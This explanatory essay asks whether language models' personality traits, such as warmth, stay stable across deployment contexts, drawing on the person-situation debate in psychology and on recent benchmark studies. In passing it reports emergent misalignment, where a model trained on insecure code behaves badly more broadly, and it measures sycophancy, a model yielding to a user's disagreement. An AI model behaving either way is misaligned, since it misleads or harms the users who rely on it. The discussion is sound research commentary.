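# Are the personality traits of language models stable across contexts of use?

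## What it would mean for a model's trait to be stable

A large language model is a program that writes text, having learned from a very large body of writing how text tends to continue. Companies may use the same model to handle refunds for a shop, tutor a teenager in algebra, advise a patient on whether a rash needs a doctor, and keep a lonely person company. Users and developers describe these models with words for human character traits, such as warm, deferential, cautious and honest. A trait is a tendency to behave in a certain way that should hold over many occasions, whereas a state is how strongly the tendency shows at one moment. One friendly reply is evidence of a state. Someone who calls the model warm is predicting that its other replies will be warm too, perhaps even in settings nobody has tried yet.

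Suppose an operator (a business that deploys a model) has tested its model at length in customer service, found it warm, and now wants to use it to give medical advice. This changes the deployment context, meaning the task, role and setting in which people use the model. How much the operator can infer from the customer service tests about the model's warmth when giving medical advice depends on the model's cross-situational consistency, the degree to which its behaviour in one situation predicts its behaviour in another.

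The operator might hope for the same amount of warmth in every context. A mean-level shift, in which a change of context raises or lowers a trait's average expression, would make that impossible. Or the operator might want only what psychologists call rank-order consistency, where the warmest of several models in customer service is also the warmest in medical advice. A model can be much less warm in medical advice than in customer service and still be the warmest of the group.

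The operator may also have made the model warmer by fine-tuning it, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. If all the examples were customer-service chats, customer service is in-domain and medical advice is out-of-domain. The operator needs to know whether the model is also warmer out-of-domain, and neither a steady average level of warmth nor a steady ranking among other models would show this.

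### How a model gets its character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, gives an account of how a model acquires its default persona, the assistant character it shows when nobody has requested another. In pretraining, the model learns to predict how documents continue. Many documents are by or about people, and predicting them well takes some representation of those people. For instance, to continue a story in which a man must write a job reference for a rival, it helps to represent what the man wants. The model thus learns to simulate many characters, or personas. Developers then train it further on dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", reinforcing helpful and accurate replies and discouraging harmful ones. On this account, the later training refines one of the many characters into the default persona.

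The operator adds the last layer with a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. The prompt may only describe the job, or it may also give the model an assigned persona, which is a personality or role to adopt.

The account supports two opposite guesses about stability. If a single Assistant character produces every reply, its traits should hold across contexts. Marks and colleagues use this idea to explain emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on bad examples of one narrow kind, such as insecure code, goes on to behave badly in many other ways. They reason that someone who slips security holes into code is more likely to be malicious in other ways too. But the model also learned many other characters, and a change of task might draw on different ones. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) lean towards this second guess in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*. They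 argue that pretraining text comes from sources with clashing values and that later training mostly alters style, so nothing guarantees that a model's values will hold from one deployment context to the next. Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is, so stability has to be measured.

### What researchers measure

Most studies use the Big Five, a standard description of human personality along five dimensions: openness to experience, conscientiousness (being orderly and dependable), extraversion, agreeableness, and neuroticism (proneness to anxiety and low mood). Warmth is closest to agreeableness. Honesty doesn't clearly fit any of the five, which is one reason some researchers test it separately.

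Researchers usually score a model's trait in one of three ways, the easiest of which is a self-report questionnaire. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025) asked models to rate the 44 statements of the Big Five Inventory from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They also wrote a version better suited to language models, in which "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects".

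Another way is to have a second model rate what the first one writes. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) told seven models to play people with weak, moderate or strong signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and describe a working day. Three of those models then scored all the descriptions without seeing the instructions. Five psychologists scored 20 of the descriptions, and their average ratings agreed closely with the models' ratings.

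Researchers can also observe the choices a model makes in tasks. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) measured risk-taking by how many of 32 cards a model would turn over when some carried penalties. They measured sycophancy, the habit of yielding to the user's opinion, by whether a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed.

These measures need not change together. When Han and colleagues prompted models to be agreeable, the models' questionnaire scores for agreeableness rose sharply, but their tendency to yield to the user hardly changed. A claim that a trait is stable therefore applies only to a particular measure of it. There are also serious doubts about whether questionnaires written for people measure traits in models at all.

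### Four kinds of stability

Psychologists distinguish stability over time from consistency across situations. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) lists both among six defining features of a personality trait. The other four are that a trait is internal, differs between individuals, influences behaviour and usefully summarises that behaviour. For models, a finer division helps because a score can be stable in four different ways.

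A trait is stable under repetition if the model answers similarly when a researcher asks the same question again in a fresh conversation. Models often do very well on this test. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), models played patients and filled in a clinical questionnaire 50 times. For 30% of the combinations of question and condition, all 50 runs gave exactly the same score.

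A trait is stable under rewording if its score stays about the same when the phrasing or order of the prompt changes but the meaning does not. Tosato and colleagues shuffled the order of the questions in 250 ways, with sampling randomness at its minimum, and found that even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, scores had a standard deviation of over 0.3 points on the five-point scale. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues found a smaller effect, with three equivalent versions of their persona prompt accounting for less than 1% of the variation in scores. The two findings are compatible because the first study changed the questionnaire, while the second changed the description of the character, and a detailed description of a disorder probably leaves a model's answers less room to vary.

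**Over a long conversation.** Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues also ran neutral chats of 18 turns. Between turns 6 and 18, the self-reports of models playing a person with strong ADHD changed by only 0.2 points on a 36-point scale, while raters' scores for what the models wrote fell by 3.5 points. The simulated eating-disorder patients' questionnaire scores were nearly identical across separate runs, but they rose over a neutral dialogue of nine exchanges in four of the five models tested.

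**Stability across deployment contexts** is the kind the operator needs, and the other three kinds do not establish it. Repeating a question in one setting, however many times, doesn't show how the model would answer in another. *PTCBENCH* (2026) reports that personality scores hardly varied over five trials under neutral conditions but changed when the test supplied a location or a life event. In several locations, the conscientiousness score of AutoGen, a framework for building agents out of language models, fell by nearly 20 points on the benchmark's scale.

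The best side-by-side comparison comes from Trhlik and colleagues. They had models choose between pairs of countries (which has better "vibes", which is more democratic) while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. For Llama-3.3-70B, a mid-sized open model, changing the writing task led to different choices in 22 of 60 comparisons between conditions (37%). Rewording did so in 10%, and changing the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, in 5%. Opinions about countries aren't personality traits, and the researchers picked this model for the check partly because it was sensitive to context. Still, the usual robustness tests, rewording and temperature, would have missed most of its sensitivity to the writing task, which is what matters for deployment.

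The narrower kinds of stability are still worth measuring. If a model's warmth in customer service varies widely from one run to the next, its score there will be a poor predictor of its score elsewhere, even if context has no effect. Researchers can't tell an effect of context from noise unless they know how much scores vary when the same test is repeated.

### Splitting a score into parts

Several models, each tested several times in several contexts, give enough data to separate these influences. The usual decomposition is:

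score = overall mean + model + context + model-by-context interaction + noise

or, for model $m$ in context $c$ on repetition $r$,

$$y_{mcr} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_c + \gamma_{mc} + \varepsilon_{mcr}$$

The model term $\alpha_m$ is the difference between a model's average over all contexts and the overall mean, and it is the term closest to a general trait. The context term $\beta_c$ is the mean-level shift that all models share in a context. The interaction $\gamma_{mc}$ is the part of the score specific to this model in this context, and its contribution to the total variation is the interaction variance. In *Understanding the P×S Aspect of Within-Person Variation*, Lakey (2016) calculates the interaction for people by subtracting the individual's own mean and the situation's mean from the score in one cell of the table, then adding back the overall mean. The same calculation applies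 to models.

Interaction can't be separated from noise when there is only one measurement per cell or when the analysis leaves out the interaction term. *Measure what Matters* (2025) tested assigned personas in a range of scenarios and attributed about 39% of the variation in responses to the scenario and under 4% to the persona. The analysis had no interaction term, so any tendency of particular personas to respond in their own way to particular scenarios was counted in the remainder, as the paper notes. Personas could therefore matter more than their share of under 4% suggests.

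The shares also depend on what a study varies. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues attributed 92% of the variation in self-reports to the persona, but they compared personas with almost no symptoms to personas with severe ones, and all of them described a working day.

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) ran the full decomposition on a large scale in *Machine individuality*. Ten open models rated over 100,000 words on 14 scales such as emotional tone and morality, five times each. The model-by-word interaction accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for how masculine or feminine it is. A model's peculiarities on one scale also helped to predict those on the others, which noise would not do. The "situations" here are single words, which are very different from settings such as customer service or medicine, and they leave open whether the pattern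 holds in richer contexts.

### A worked example

Both tables show invented warmth scores, on a scale from 0 to 100, for three models in three deployment contexts.

*Table 1 (invented numbers)*

| | Customer service | Medical advice | Personal conversation | Model mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Model B | 70 | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Model C | 60 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Context mean | 70 | 50 | 60 | 60 |

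*Table 2 (invented numbers)*

| | Customer service | Medical advice | Personal conversation | Model mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Model B | 70 | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Model C | 60 | 50 | 70 | 60 |
| Context mean | 70 | 50 | 60 | 60 |

The bottom rows of the two tables are identical, so a study that reported only average warmth by context would get the same results for both, including a 20-point drop from customer service to medical advice. Context accounts for exactly half of the variation in each table. In Table 1, differences between the models account for the other half, with A always 10 points warmer than B and B always 10 points warmer than C. In Table 2, the models have the same mean, and the interaction between model and context accounts for the other half. For model A in medical advice, Lakey's formula gives an interaction of 40 − 60 − 50 + 60 = −10, so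 A is 10 points colder there than its own average and the general drop would predict.

Spearman's correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from 1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to −1 (the reverse order). Between any two contexts, it is 1 in Table 1 and −0.5 in Table 2. Kendall's W measures agreement among any number of rankings, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). It is 1 in Table 1 and 0 in Table 2, because every model in Table 2 ranks first once, second once and third once.

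The intraclass correlation uses scores instead of ranks. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) describes it as the variance of interest divided by the total variance. The paper distinguishes a version for consistency, which ignores shifts common to all subjects, from a version for absolute agreement, which such shifts lower. For Table 1, consistency is 1 and absolute agreement is only 0.5. Consistency is the relevant figure for an operator who wants the warmest model, and absolute agreement is the relevant one for an operator who has promised customers a certain level of warmth.

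The meaning of a stable ranking depends on what was ranked. *Stick to your Role!* (2024) correlated personal values across conversation topics, but it ranked fictional characters and real people simulated by a single model, so the result describes how well a model keeps its roles apart. Trhlik and colleagues ranked nine models by the emotions and Big Five traits in texts written for five tasks. Agreement among the rankings, measured by Kendall's W, averaged 0.66. Five unrelated rankings would average 0.2, so a fair part of the order persisted across tasks. But the scores typically differed by only 0.3 percentage points, and an order based on such small differences may not matter much to a user.

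A model with low rank-order consistency can still behave predictably. If the scores in Table 2 came out the same next month, Model A would be reliably very warm with customers and cool with patients. This is an if-then pattern, a stable rule that links kinds of situation to kinds of behaviour. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes this idea in its definition of a persona, which requires consistent values but not identical behaviour, "such that persona and situation together predict behavior". Harry and Feng (2026), in *Personas Are Not People*, make a similar point about simulated human populations. A simulated person may behave differently at work and at home just because everybody does, and only the interaction between person and situation shows whether any of the change is particular to that individual.

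The operator has more work to do if Table 2 is true than if Table 1 is. Suppose it knows that model A scores 80 for warmth in customer service, and has read that the average warmth of the three models falls by 20 points from customer service to medical advice. It would predict that model A scores 60 in medical advice. That is correct in Table 1, but in Table 2 the true score is 40, which the operator can find out only by testing model A on medical advice.

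## How consistent people are across situations

People usually expect someone's personality to carry over from one situation to another. Someone who has found a colleague honest in a few dealings at work will usually expect her to be honest about money, with her family and at cards. An operator makes the same assumption about a model when they expect one that is warm in customer service to be warm when giving medical advice. Psychologists have been testing this assumption about people since the 1920s. They have found that a single act is a poor predictor of another act in a different situation, but that an average over many acts predicts another such average much better. For decades they argued about which of these results matters more, in a dispute known as the person-situation debate.

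### Testing children's honesty

In the 1920s, many American schools taught honesty through stories and precepts, assuming that a child who learned it in class would practise it elsewhere. Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May examined that assumption in the Character Education Inquiry, whose first volume, *Studies in Deceit*, came out in 1928. The Inquiry gave 10,865 pupils tests of deception that took each of them about four hours (Fairchild, 2006).

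Every test gave children a chance to deceive that seemed safe, but the researchers could check what each child did. In one classroom test, pupils took a vocabulary test and the researchers secretly copied their papers. At a later session, the pupils marked their original papers with an answer key, and the researchers compared these with the copies to find any answers the pupils had improved. Another test asked children to solve a puzzle with their eyes shut. In one version, the chance of succeeding three times in a row without peeping was 1 in 4,096. To test for stealing, the researchers left a dime in each child's box of puzzles and numbered the boxes by seat so they could tell who had taken it. The full set had 22 chances to cheat in classwork, four in athletic contests, two in party games and one in work done at home, along with chances to steal and questions that children might be tempted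 to answer with a lie.

Hartshorne and May concluded that "neither deceit nor honesty are unified character traits". According to what they called the doctrine of specificity, a child's conduct depends on the situation, what the child has learned in similar situations, and whether the child sees what the act implies. They doubted that children had a general honesty that a teacher could strengthen. May had already argued at a 1928 conference that habits "transfer only to situations that have elements in common". Similarly, a model that developers train to be honest in one subject area may not be honest in others.

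The Inquiry's own results suggest that the doctrine was too strong. Honesty was correlated with intelligence and social background, and deception ran in families. If conduct depended on the situation alone, facts about the child would not predict it. Some of these correlations may hold only in certain situations, since a bright child has less need to cheat on a vocabulary test, but they are compatible with a weak general tendency.

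### Mischel's ceiling and the replies to it

Walter Mischel reviewed the Inquiry and later research in *Personality and Assessment* (1968). He found that the correlation between behaviour in one situation and behaviour in another seldom exceeded 0.3, or 0.4 at most. Correlations between personality tests and behaviour had about the same upper limit. He concluded that nobody had demonstrated broad consistency, except perhaps in intelligence, and that the idea of traits as broad dispositions was "untenable". Psychologists on this side, who became known as situationists, inferred that situations matter more than personality and that everyday judgements of character are largely mistaken. Mischel later protested that he had never denied that personality exists.

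Psychologists still interpret these correlations very differently. Fleeson (2004), in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, infers from them that the most talkative people at a party are unlikely to be the most talkative in a seminar. David Funder says in his textbook chapter *The Person-Situation Debate* (W. W. Norton) that the most talkative person at the party will probably also be the most talkative in the queue at a motor vehicle office.

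The arithmetic favours Fleeson here. Suppose that talkativeness follows a normal distribution in both settings, with a correlation of 0.4 between them. The most talkative of 20 people in one setting will then come top in the other about one time in six, which beats the chance rate of one in twenty but is far from probable. For two people picked at random, the probability that they keep their order is

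$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

This gives 60% for a correlation of 0.3 and 63% for 0.4, compared with 50% for guessing. If models were as inconsistent as Mischel thought people were, an operator who chose the warmer of two models based on one customer-service reply from each would get the warmer medical reply only about six times in ten.

Funder's better argument is that 0.4 is not a small correlation. He calculates that it raises the accuracy of a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a trainee will succeed, from 50% to 70%. He and Daniel Ozer also took famous experiments that seemed to show the power of the situation and converted their results into correlations. In Stanley Milgram's experiments, where an experimenter told people to give a stranger what they believed were electric shocks, the isolation of the victim correlated with obedience at 0.42. In other experiments, helping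 correlated at −0.38 with the number of bystanders and at −0.39 with being in a hurry. A later review put the typical effect of a situation in a social-psychology experiment at just 0.21.

Traits are weak predictors of behavior, but that does not mean situations are strong ones. It also does not mean the two are equally important, because the size of a situational effect depends on how drastically the experimenters changed the situation.

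### Averaging over occasions

Seymour Epstein made the most influential reply in *The Stability of Behavior* (1979). He argued that a single act is a poor measure of a person for the same reason that a single question is a poor exam. He had people record their feelings and behaviour every day for several weeks, then compared their averages for odd-numbered and even-numbered days. One day's records predicted another's poorly, but the averages agreed more closely as he included more days.

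The Spearman-Brown formula gives the size of this effect. Suppose that each observation is the sum of a person's long-run average and a deviation, and that the deviations on different occasions are unrelated. Let $r$ be the correlation between two single occasions. This is the share of the variation that comes from differences between people's long-run averages. Averaging over $k$ occasions leaves those differences alone and divides the variance of the deviations by $k$, so the correlation between two such averages is

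$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

With $r = 0.2$, deviations have four times the variance of the differences between people. Averaging over 10 occasions reduces their variance from 4 to 0.4, and the correlation rises to 1/1.4, about 0.71. The last column below uses the earlier formula for two people keeping their order.

| Occasions in each average | Correlation between averages | Chance that two people keep their order |
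|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 56% |
| 5 | 0.56 | 69% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 75% |
| 25 | 0.86 | 83% |
| 100 | 0.96 | 91% |

Low consistency of single acts is therefore compatible with high consistency of averages, and the same people show both in this calculation. The differences between people are small compared with the variation in each person's behaviour, but they stay the same from one occasion to the next, while the variation cancels out in the average. The consistency of averages is the relevant figure for someone choosing a flatmate, who cares about behaviour over the next year. The consistency of single acts is more relevant to judging whether a witness is lying on a particular afternoon.

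The formula assumes that deviations are unrelated from one occasion to the next, a limitation that matters a great deal for language models. The assumption fails if a person responds to a particular kind of situation in the same peculiar way each time, and averaging more occasions of that kind then doesn't remove the peculiarity. For example, the single-act correlation could stay at 0.2 while the deviations' variance of 4 is split into 1 for the interaction between person and situation and 3 for noise.

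| What is compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One act with one act in a different situation | 0.20 |
| 25 acts in one situation with 25 acts in one other situation | 0.47 |
| 25 acts in one situation with 25 more in the same situation | 0.94 |
| 25 acts in 25 situations with 25 acts in 25 other situations | 0.86 |

The correlation in the second row can never exceed 0.5, no matter how many acts are averaged. If these numbers apply to a language model, an operator with a million customer-service transcripts can measure the model's warmth in customer service very accurately, but can predict its warmth in medical advice only moderately well. To get a good measure of the model's general warmth, the operator would need to sample many different situations.

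Mischel and Philip Peake (1982) raised this objection to Epstein's method using observations of conscientiousness in college students. Averaging repeated observations made the same behaviour, such as coming to class on time, much more predictable from one period to another, but it hardly raised the correlations between different conscientious behaviours. Epstein's method does find consistency, but the kind depends on whether the average covers many occasions or many situations.

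### Wide variation around a stable average

Fleeson studied behaviour in ordinary life. His participants carried electronic organisers for a few weeks and, several times a day, rated on a scale from 1 to 7 how extraverted, agreeable, conscientious, emotionally stable and intellectual their current behaviour was. The ratings of these momentary states formed a distribution for each person on each trait.

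A typical person varied more in these behaviours from one moment to the next than people's averages differed from each other. The behaviours varied as much within a person as happiness and distress, which most people think of as passing moods. In *Toward a Structure- and Process-Integrated View of Personality* (2001), which reports three such studies, Fleeson writes that the typical person regularly showed nearly every level of every trait. He and Patrick Gallagher later pooled experience-sampling studies of more than 800 people and, according to the review *How Stable, Really?*, again found more variation within people than between them. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026), Harry, Ngong and colleagues analysed Reddit posts scored by a language model and found that about 73% of the variation was within people, a figure that includes measurement error.

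Yet when Fleeson compared each participant's average in one week with the same person's average in another, the correlations were around 0.9. Averaging many ratings can produce correlations this high even when single ratings correlate weakly. Five ratings a day for a week make 35, and if the correlation between single occasions is 0.2, averages of 35 would correlate at 0.90 by the Spearman-Brown formula.

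Fleeson thinks that both sides were right, situationists such as Mischel about momentary behaviour and trait theorists about trends. That seems correct, but it only partly answers Mischel, because one week of a student's life contains much the same lectures, meals and parties as the next. A correlation of 0.9 between weeks shows that a person's average is stable when the mix of situations is stable, not that their behaviour at parties predicts their behaviour in seminars. The participants also rated themselves, so someone who thinks of himself as outgoing may have rated himself that way each time. The diary study *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well‐being* acknowledges that researchers still dispute what averaged states capture.

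In 2015, Fleeson and Eranda Jayawickreme set out Whole Trait Theory, which incorporates these findings. Its descriptive half defines a trait as a person's distribution of states, including both its average and its spread. Some people reliably vary more than others, and in the 2001 studies the people whose extraversion varied most also reacted most to cues that invite extraverted behaviour. In the explanatory half, a person's goals, beliefs and interpretations of events produce these states. For example, a newcomer who wants friends and sees a dinner as a chance to make some will act more extraverted there than usual. This half is harder to test because researchers cannot observe goals and interpretations as directly as behaviour.

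The descriptive half is immediately useful for models. Two models may both average 60 for warmth, while one stays between 55 and 65 and the other ranges from 20 to 100. An operator worried that a model might reply coldly to a frightened patient needs to know that spread.

### If-then patterns

In later work, Mischel and Yuichi Shoda treated some of the inconsistency as part of personality. They described a person by a set of if-then patterns, such as being friendly to customers and curt with superiors year after year, and called the set a behavioural signature.

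The best-known evidence comes from a 1994 study by Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright at a summer camp for children with behavioural problems. Over six weeks, observers recorded what the children did in five recurring situations: a peer teased or provoked the child, a peer made a friendly approach, or an adult praised, warned or punished the child. Aggression depended heavily on the situation, so the researchers compared each child with the other children in the same situation to remove the effect it had on all of them.

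This gave each child a profile of the situations in which they were more or less aggressive than the other children. Two children with similar overall aggression might have different profiles, with one unusually aggressive when an adult gave a warning and the other when a peer approached. To test whether the profiles reflected more than chance, the researchers split the occasions into two sets and correlated each child's profile in one set with their profile in the other. For verbal aggression, the profiles tended to recur, though more clearly for some children than for others.

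In terms of the variance decomposition, the camp study measured the interaction between person and situation and showed that part of it repeats. A researcher who looked only at how well aggression towards adults predicted aggression towards peers would have dismissed the same behaviour as inconsistency. However, correlations between profiles of only five points are imprecise, and children at a camp for behavioural problems may react unusually sharply. The study also took many hours of observation, which is one reason psychologists have far less evidence of this kind than questionnaire scores.

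Mischel and Shoda explained the patterns in 1995 with the cognitive-affective personality system. In this theory, a situation affects people through their interpretations, expectations, feelings, goals and abilities, which are linked differently in different people. A child who interprets an adult's warning as a humiliation may lash out, while one who interprets it as ordinary advice will not. A person's links can stay the same while their behaviour changes from situation to situation.

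### Situations that hide traits and situations that show them

Some situations leave little room for personality. Nearly all drivers stop at a red light, whether they are bold or timid. At a yellow light, bold drivers tend to speed up and timid ones tend to brake. Psychologists call the red light a strong situation and the yellow light a weak one. Mischel wrote in 1973 that a situation is strong to the degree that everyone interprets it the same way, expects the same response to be appropriate, has a reason to give that response and knows how to give it. Later researchers listed four things that make a work situation strong: clear instructions, instructions that agree with each other, limits on what a person is free to do, and serious consequences.

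The idea has some support. Rustin Meyer, Reeshad Dalal and Silvia Bonaccio (2009) found that conscientiousness predicted job performance better in occupations that gave people more latitude. But Ulrike Maaß and Matthias Ziegler (2017) found that strong cues did not weaken the link between narcissism and self-promotion. Some psychologists have complained that their colleagues assume the idea is true more often than they test it.

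Even when people are free to act as they choose, a trait shows only if the situation gives them an occasion to express it, a principle known as trait activation. People can't display honesty when they have nothing to gain by lying, so Hartshorne and May had to build a temptation into every test. Robert Tett and Hal Guterman (2000) asked people what they would do in various scenarios and found that trait scores predicted the answers better when the scenario was more relevant to the trait. People were also more consistent between two scenarios when both were relevant.

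These two ideas affect how an operator should interpret a comparison of models. A system prompt that dictates the wording of every refund message creates a strong situation, and three models that sound identical under it may sound quite different with a lonely user. A test cannot measure a model's tendency to yield if the user never disagrees with it. A low correlation between a trait's measurements in two contexts may mean that the trait is specific to each context, or only that one context gave it no chance to appear.

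### What to test in models

The human findings supply three tests, and a model could pass any one of them while failing another.

To test whether a model's average scores are stable, a researcher gives it many tasks from a defined mix of contexts, divides the tasks at random into two sets and compares the average scores. The mix has to resemble the uses the researcher wants to predict.

Testing for stable differences between individuals means checking whether several models keep the same rank order on a trait across contexts. Each model's score should be an average over many tasks, because single replies could make even very consistent models look unreliable. Mischel's correlations of 0.3 to 0.4 for single acts should be compared only with correlations between single replies, and Fleeson's 0.9 for weekly averages only with correlations between averages.

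To test whether a model has repeatable if-then patterns, a researcher calculates the interaction between model and context, then repeats the measurement with new tasks. If the model is again unusually cool when giving medical advice, the operator can plan for it.

Models lack some of what keeps a person's weekly average so steady. A person's memories, job, reputation and friends carry over from day to day, and people also seek out situations that suit them, which makes their weeks more alike. A model usually begins a new conversation with no memory of the others, unless the product supplies one, and operators and users choose its situations. However, researchers can put a model through the same situation a thousand times with no memory of the earlier attempts, which Hartshorne and May could never do with a child.

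Fatigue, hunger and illness also account for some of the variation in people's behaviour, and their bodies may account for some of its consistency. Funder notes that expressive behaviour, such as how loudly people talk and how much they gesture, tends to be more consistent across situations than behaviour aimed at a goal, such as trying to impress someone. A model that only writes text can't talk aloud or gesture. Its habits of phrasing may persist in a similar way, but this would have to be tested separately.

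The hardest part of the human studies to reproduce with language models is the population. Correlations between situations measure how well a group of different individuals keeps its order, and the Inquiry had thousands of children. Copies of one model share the same parameters, so a thousand conversations with them are a thousand observations of one individual. Distinct models are scarce, and those from one developer may share so much training that they are more like related individuals than unrelated ones. Three models can be ranked in only six orders, so two unrelated rankings will match perfectly one time in six. Even with ten models, the number that Kriegmair and Wulff tested, an observed correlation of 0.3 between two contexts would have a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.8, and only testing more models would narrow that range much.

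## Personality questionnaires given in different contexts

A common way to test whether a model's traits are stable is to give it a personality inventory written for people, change something about the test or its setting, and give it again. If the scores change, the researcher infers that the trait depends on whatever was changed. A model can answer 44 questions with 44 digits, so researchers can easily repeat the test thousands of times. The main studies have varied features of the test itself, which are the easiest things to change, such as the order of the questions, their wording, or an opening sentence about an imaginary place. None of them gave the inventory to a model in the middle of a task such as handling a refund or teaching algebra.

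The earliest studies tested each model only once. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2024) introduced the TRAIT benchmark, which tied each questionnaire item to five situations, so that a model responded to specific situations as well as to general descriptions of itself. Tosato and colleagues point out, however, that TRAIT focused mainly on the average level of each trait, not on how much the responses varied.

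### Rearranging the test

Tosato and colleagues' PERSIST framework measures that variation by changing one feature of the test at a time. The team tested 25 open models, ranging from 1 billion to 685 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and collected more than 2 million responses. They used the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad, which has 27 statements about manipulativeness, narcissism and callousness. They measured instability mainly by the standard deviation of a model's answers to the same question over repeated runs.

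Larger models answered more consistently than smaller ones. They also rated themselves as more open, conscientious, extraverted and agreeable, and as less neurotic and manipulative, often to a degree rarely seen in people. The two results may be connected, since a model that nearly always answers 5 has little room to vary. In the largest models, answers to a single question still had a spread of over 0.3 points, but trait scores should vary less because each averages eight to ten questions. If the deviations on different questions were unrelated, the average of nine would have a spread of only about 0.1. The spread would be wider if a new question order pushed many answers in the same direction.

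Question order can affect a model's answers only when the earlier questions and answers are still in its context. With sampling randomness at its minimum, a model gives the same answer to a question asked in a fresh conversation, regardless of the order of the other questions. The shuffling experiment therefore tests how much a model's next answer depends on what it has just said. This is the manipulation most relevant to deployment, because real conversations also differ in what came before.

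The team had a model write 100 paraphrases of each question, which two of the researchers checked. Paraphrasing caused about as much variation as shuffling in the 19 models with fewer than 50 billion parameters, and more than shuffling in the four larger ones. Rewriting the statements to suit a language model did not significantly change the variation, so the fact that the questions were written for humans is not enough to explain it.

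Assigned personas moved the scores in the expected directions. Models gave steadier answers when playing a Buddhist monk than as the default assistant, and less steady answers when playing a character with schizophrenia.

Tosato and colleagues also found that letting models write out their reasoning before answering made their answers vary more, although many of the models became more certain of each digit they gave. They suggest that a model writes a different justification each time and then picks the digit that fits it. Keeping the earlier questions in the conversation, instead of asking each one alone, made the four largest models more consistent and the smaller ones much less consistent.

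Tosato and colleagues infer that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behaviour, and they warn against relying on them for medical or financial advice. These conclusions go well beyond the evidence, because the model's task in every condition was to take a psychological test and reply with a single digit. Even when the model was told to play a teacher, it only answered test items and did no teaching. PERSIST therefore shows only how much questionnaire scores vary when the task stays the same.

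### Imaginary places and life events

*PTCBENCH* comes closer to changing the context. It uses the NEO Five-Factor Inventory, a Big Five questionnaire on which each trait can score up to 60. Its 39,240 records come from four models (Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-OSS-120b) and two agent systems (AutoGen and CAMEL). Each model and agent system took the inventory under neutral instructions, and again after a prompt placed it in one of six locations (a bar, a restaurant, a campus, a home, a vehicle or a workplace) or one of six life events (childbirth, divorce, a new relationship, marriage, graduation or job loss).

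The neutral scores were steady partly because the researchers repeated any assessment whose runs disagreed too much. The situations produced large shifts. After an imaginary divorce, GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6. Claude Sonnet 4's neuroticism rose by more than 14 points after the worst events. Gemini 2.0 Flash's extraversion rose by up to 9.3 points after an imaginary new relationship or marriage.

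Both agent systems ran on GPT-4o-mini. In the imaginary locations, conscientiousness scores typically fell by about 2 points for GPT-4o-mini alone and by 4 to 6 for CAMEL, but by nearly 20 for AutoGen in several locations. Since the underlying model was the same, the difference must come from the surrounding software and its instructions. An operator who has tested a bare model therefore can't assume that an agent built on it will get similar scores.

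AutoGen's answers were almost as repeatable in the imaginary situations as under neutral instructions (the reliability of a single run was 0.91 and 0.93, respectively), although *PTCBENCH* describes the system as unstable. A system that scores low on a trait every time the prompt mentions an office has a repeatable if-then pattern, at least in how it fills in a questionnaire.

The wording of the prompt is a strong reason to doubt that these shifts would occur in deployment. The researchers told the model to "immerse yourself fully in this situation" and said that the place and the event might influence its thoughts. They also showed it its earlier scores and some of its earlier answers, then asked it to take the test again. A person given those instructions would probably guess that the experimenter wanted different answers. The prompt works rather like an assigned persona, but with a weaker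 effect. When the researchers directly told GPT-4o-mini to be high or low in extraversion, its scores under the two instructions differed by about 32 points, roughly three times the effect of the divorce.

*PTCBENCH* places models in situations such as being in a bar or having lost a job. The one kind of product this resembles is a companion app in which the operator gives the character a life story. If the story includes a divorce, the character may well sound more anxious from then on, and users may like that. A model that tutors or handles refunds has a different context, made up of a system prompt, a task and the messages of a user who wants something. For such models, the results show only that they can adjust a self-description to suit a story.

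*PTCBENCH*'s comparison of models with people is unreliable. In one table, it puts the average effect of life events on Claude Sonnet 4 at about 0.1, close to the human figure, but in the text it reports a rise of over 14 points.

### People and models on reworded scales

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, gave 60 people and four models a Chinese version of the Big Five Inventory and three reworded versions of it. One rewording described another person and asked respondents how similar they were to that person. The people took every version twice, two weeks apart, and their two sets of scores correlated at between 0.74 and 0.91. Their scores also agreed closely across versions. Each model completed every version 100 times.

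Wang and colleagues conclude that models are much less stable than people. However, they judged the people by rank-order consistency and the models by the variance of repeated scores. The published averages make it possible to apply the human standard to the models as well. These are their conscientiousness scores, on a scale from 12 to 60:

| | Original | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
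| DeepSeek | 56.4 | 58.7 | 57.1 | 59.1 |
| GPT-4o | 55.1 | 52.4 | 57.4 | 48.7 |
| ChatGLM3-6B | 38.6 | 36.9 | 31.9 | 40.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 35.5 | 43.3 | 42.1 | 45.8 |

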